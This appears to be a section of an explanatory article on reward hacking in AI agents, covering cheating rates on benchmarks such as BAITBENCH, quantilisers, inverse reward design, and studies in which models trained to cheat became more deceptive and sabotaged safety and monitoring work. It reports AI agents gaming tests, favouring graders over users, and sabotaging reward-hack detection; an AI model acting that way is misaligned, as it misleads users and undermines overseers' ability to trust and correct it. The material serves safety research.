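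Instructions had much less effect in *BAITBENCH*, the test with shortcuts planted in its data. A rule that specifically warned against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51% to 59%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no difference. Most agents that cheated had named the shortcut or questioned their own method, so pointing out the problem may not help much.

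In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played games in which they could cheat. All five cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when the prompt explicitly banned hacking, but the rates never reached zero. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect.

Newer models may follow instructions better than o3 did. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that models now sometimes follow them almost too closely, which may be why simple requests could reduce cheating on that benchmark. The *BAITBENCH* results suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task, so developers should test an instruction before relying on it.

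Instructions also have to be accurate. CAISI used to forbid agents in one security test from looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. This put agents that obeyed at a disadvantage. The new rule allows the source code and bans detailed analyses and ready-made attacks. CAISI also wants evaluators to enforce their rules, for example by failing runs that break them, because otherwise an agent that ignores a rule may get the higher score.

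### Putting less pressure on the measure

If developers can't repair a measure, they can optimise it less, for example by stopping before the true score starts to fall, as it did in the reward-model experiment. In a study of code for graphics chips that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Stopping at step 10 would have avoided much of the problem, but it would also have given up any real gains after that. To find the best stopping point, developers need some measure of true value, such as hidden tests.

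In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimisation, called a quantiliser. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the patches that human programmers would write for a bug. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. Actions that were more common in the original distribution are more likely to be picked. With q = 1%, a quantiliser picks from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary patches, while a maximiser always takes the patch with the highest score.

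This puts a limit on expected harm. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The actions the quantiliser keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of 0. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) The quantiliser's probability of choosing a, written Q(a), is therefore never more than p(a) / q. Adding up over all actions gives:

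expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a) / q) × c(a) = (1 / q) × ordinary expected harm

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Among methods that give this guarantee whatever the harms turn out to be, none has a higher expected proxy score than the quantiliser. The guarantee requires that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the quantiliser makes the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/q times as likely.

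Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary patches tampers with the tests and gets the highest possible score. The grader scores every other patch at its true quality. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and patches that tamper are of average quality.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of tampering | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
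| 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Reducing q from 1% to 0.1% makes tampering ten times as likely and raises average quality by only 0.42. But if nobody could fool the grader, a maximiser with enough patches to choose from could find one with a quality of 4 or more, well above the 2.64 that a 1% quantiliser averages.

A developer could generate 1,000 patches and choose one of the top ten at random. Taking the best of 100 patches limits harm to the same degree, because a harmful patch can be chosen only if it is among the 100. Best-of-n sampling with a modest n is therefore already fairly cautious.

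A penalty for moving away from ordinary behaviour may not limit rare harms the way choosing the best of several answers does, depending on how the developer measures distance. If an agent goes from tampering in 1 run out of 10,000 to 1 in 10 and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is only about 0.6. Choosing the best of ten answers produces a larger divergence, 1.4, but can't raise the chance of tampering above 1 in 1,000. The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used is much more sensitive to the jump to 1 in 10, rising to about 100.

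How safe a quantiliser is depends on the behaviour it starts from. In Gomez's baseline runs, agents cheated 23.6% of the time. If the cheating runs scored highest, a 10% quantiliser built on those agents could cheat every time.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If an agent makes five separate choices with q = 10%, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the ordinary distribution. Quantilising complete plans avoids this, but the developer then has to generate many of them. A quantiliser also never does anything that the ordinary distribution rules out, so it can't discover an entirely new solution. The case for quantilisers rests much more on the theorem than on experience with current agents.

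### Treating the stated measure as evidence

In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent tries to infer why the designer chose a particular measure. It assumes that the stated reward produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, but not necessarily in others.

For each reward the designer might really have wanted, the agent estimates how likely the designer would have been to state this one:

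P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the behaviour that the stated reward produces would do on the true reward in the designer's test environment. A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose a cleaning robot's owner wants either a clean floor or as much dirt removed as possible, and the robot considers the two equally likely at first. Cleaning normally is worth 2 points in either case. Dumping dirt and cleaning it up again is worth 12 points if the owner wants dirt removed, but −10 if the owner wants a clean floor. The owner tells the robot to maximise the weight of dirt removed.

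If the owner tested the robot in a room where it couldn't dump dirt, both rewards would have produced normal cleaning. An owner who wanted a clean floor could just as easily have stated either reward, so the robot still assigns them equal probability. In a new building where it can dump dirt, dumping has an expected value of 1 and normal cleaning has a value of 2, so it cleans normally.

The inference changes if the robot could have dumped dirt in the test room. With β = 0.5, an owner who wanted a clean floor would have had only about a 0.25% chance of stating the weight of dirt, because the test would have gone so badly, while an owner who wanted dirt removed would have had a 99.3% chance. The robot therefore assigns a probability of more than 99.7% to its owner wanting dirt removed, and it starts dumping dirt.

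That would be a bad mistake if the owner had failed to notice that the robot could dump dirt. The method depends on the designer having considered what was possible in the test environment, and on a list of possible true rewards that includes the right one. An agent that plans for the worst case can avoid anything the designer didn't consider, as robots in the original experiments avoided a new kind of terrain, but it may also pass up harmless improvements.

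The 2017 experiments used small simulated worlds, but nobody can write a complete list of the rewards a user of a language-model agent might have in mind. Gomez's reporting tool uses a similar idea without the mathematics, since an agent that reports a faulty test treats the test as imperfect evidence of what the user wants.

### When training rewards cheating

Reward hacking in training can affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Rogero summarises an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, told o3 what the human and the grader each preferred, then tested it when those preferences conflicted. As training progressed, the model increasingly favoured the grader.

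In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead to much broader misbehaviour. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the training hadn't rewarded any of this directly. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

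Later training on human feedback made the model behave well in casual conversation but not on more complex tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues used this to reduce the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks. One explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break rules more generally, but if it has permission to cheat, it learns only to do what it was told. Rogero notes that researchers don't yet understand well why the method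 works.

Inoculation can also leave the cheating in place but make it depend on the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment with two small Qwen models. The training prompt included a sentence saying that the test would "pass perfectly" if the model did the task without errors, and the models cheated almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but a user could easily write a similar sentence by accident.

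Jan Dubiński and colleagues examined this risk in *Conditional Misalignment* (April 2026), which Rogero cites as evidence of gaps in inoculation. They found that after common remedies, a model can behave well in standard tests but still misbehave when something in the prompt triggers it. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble those from training.
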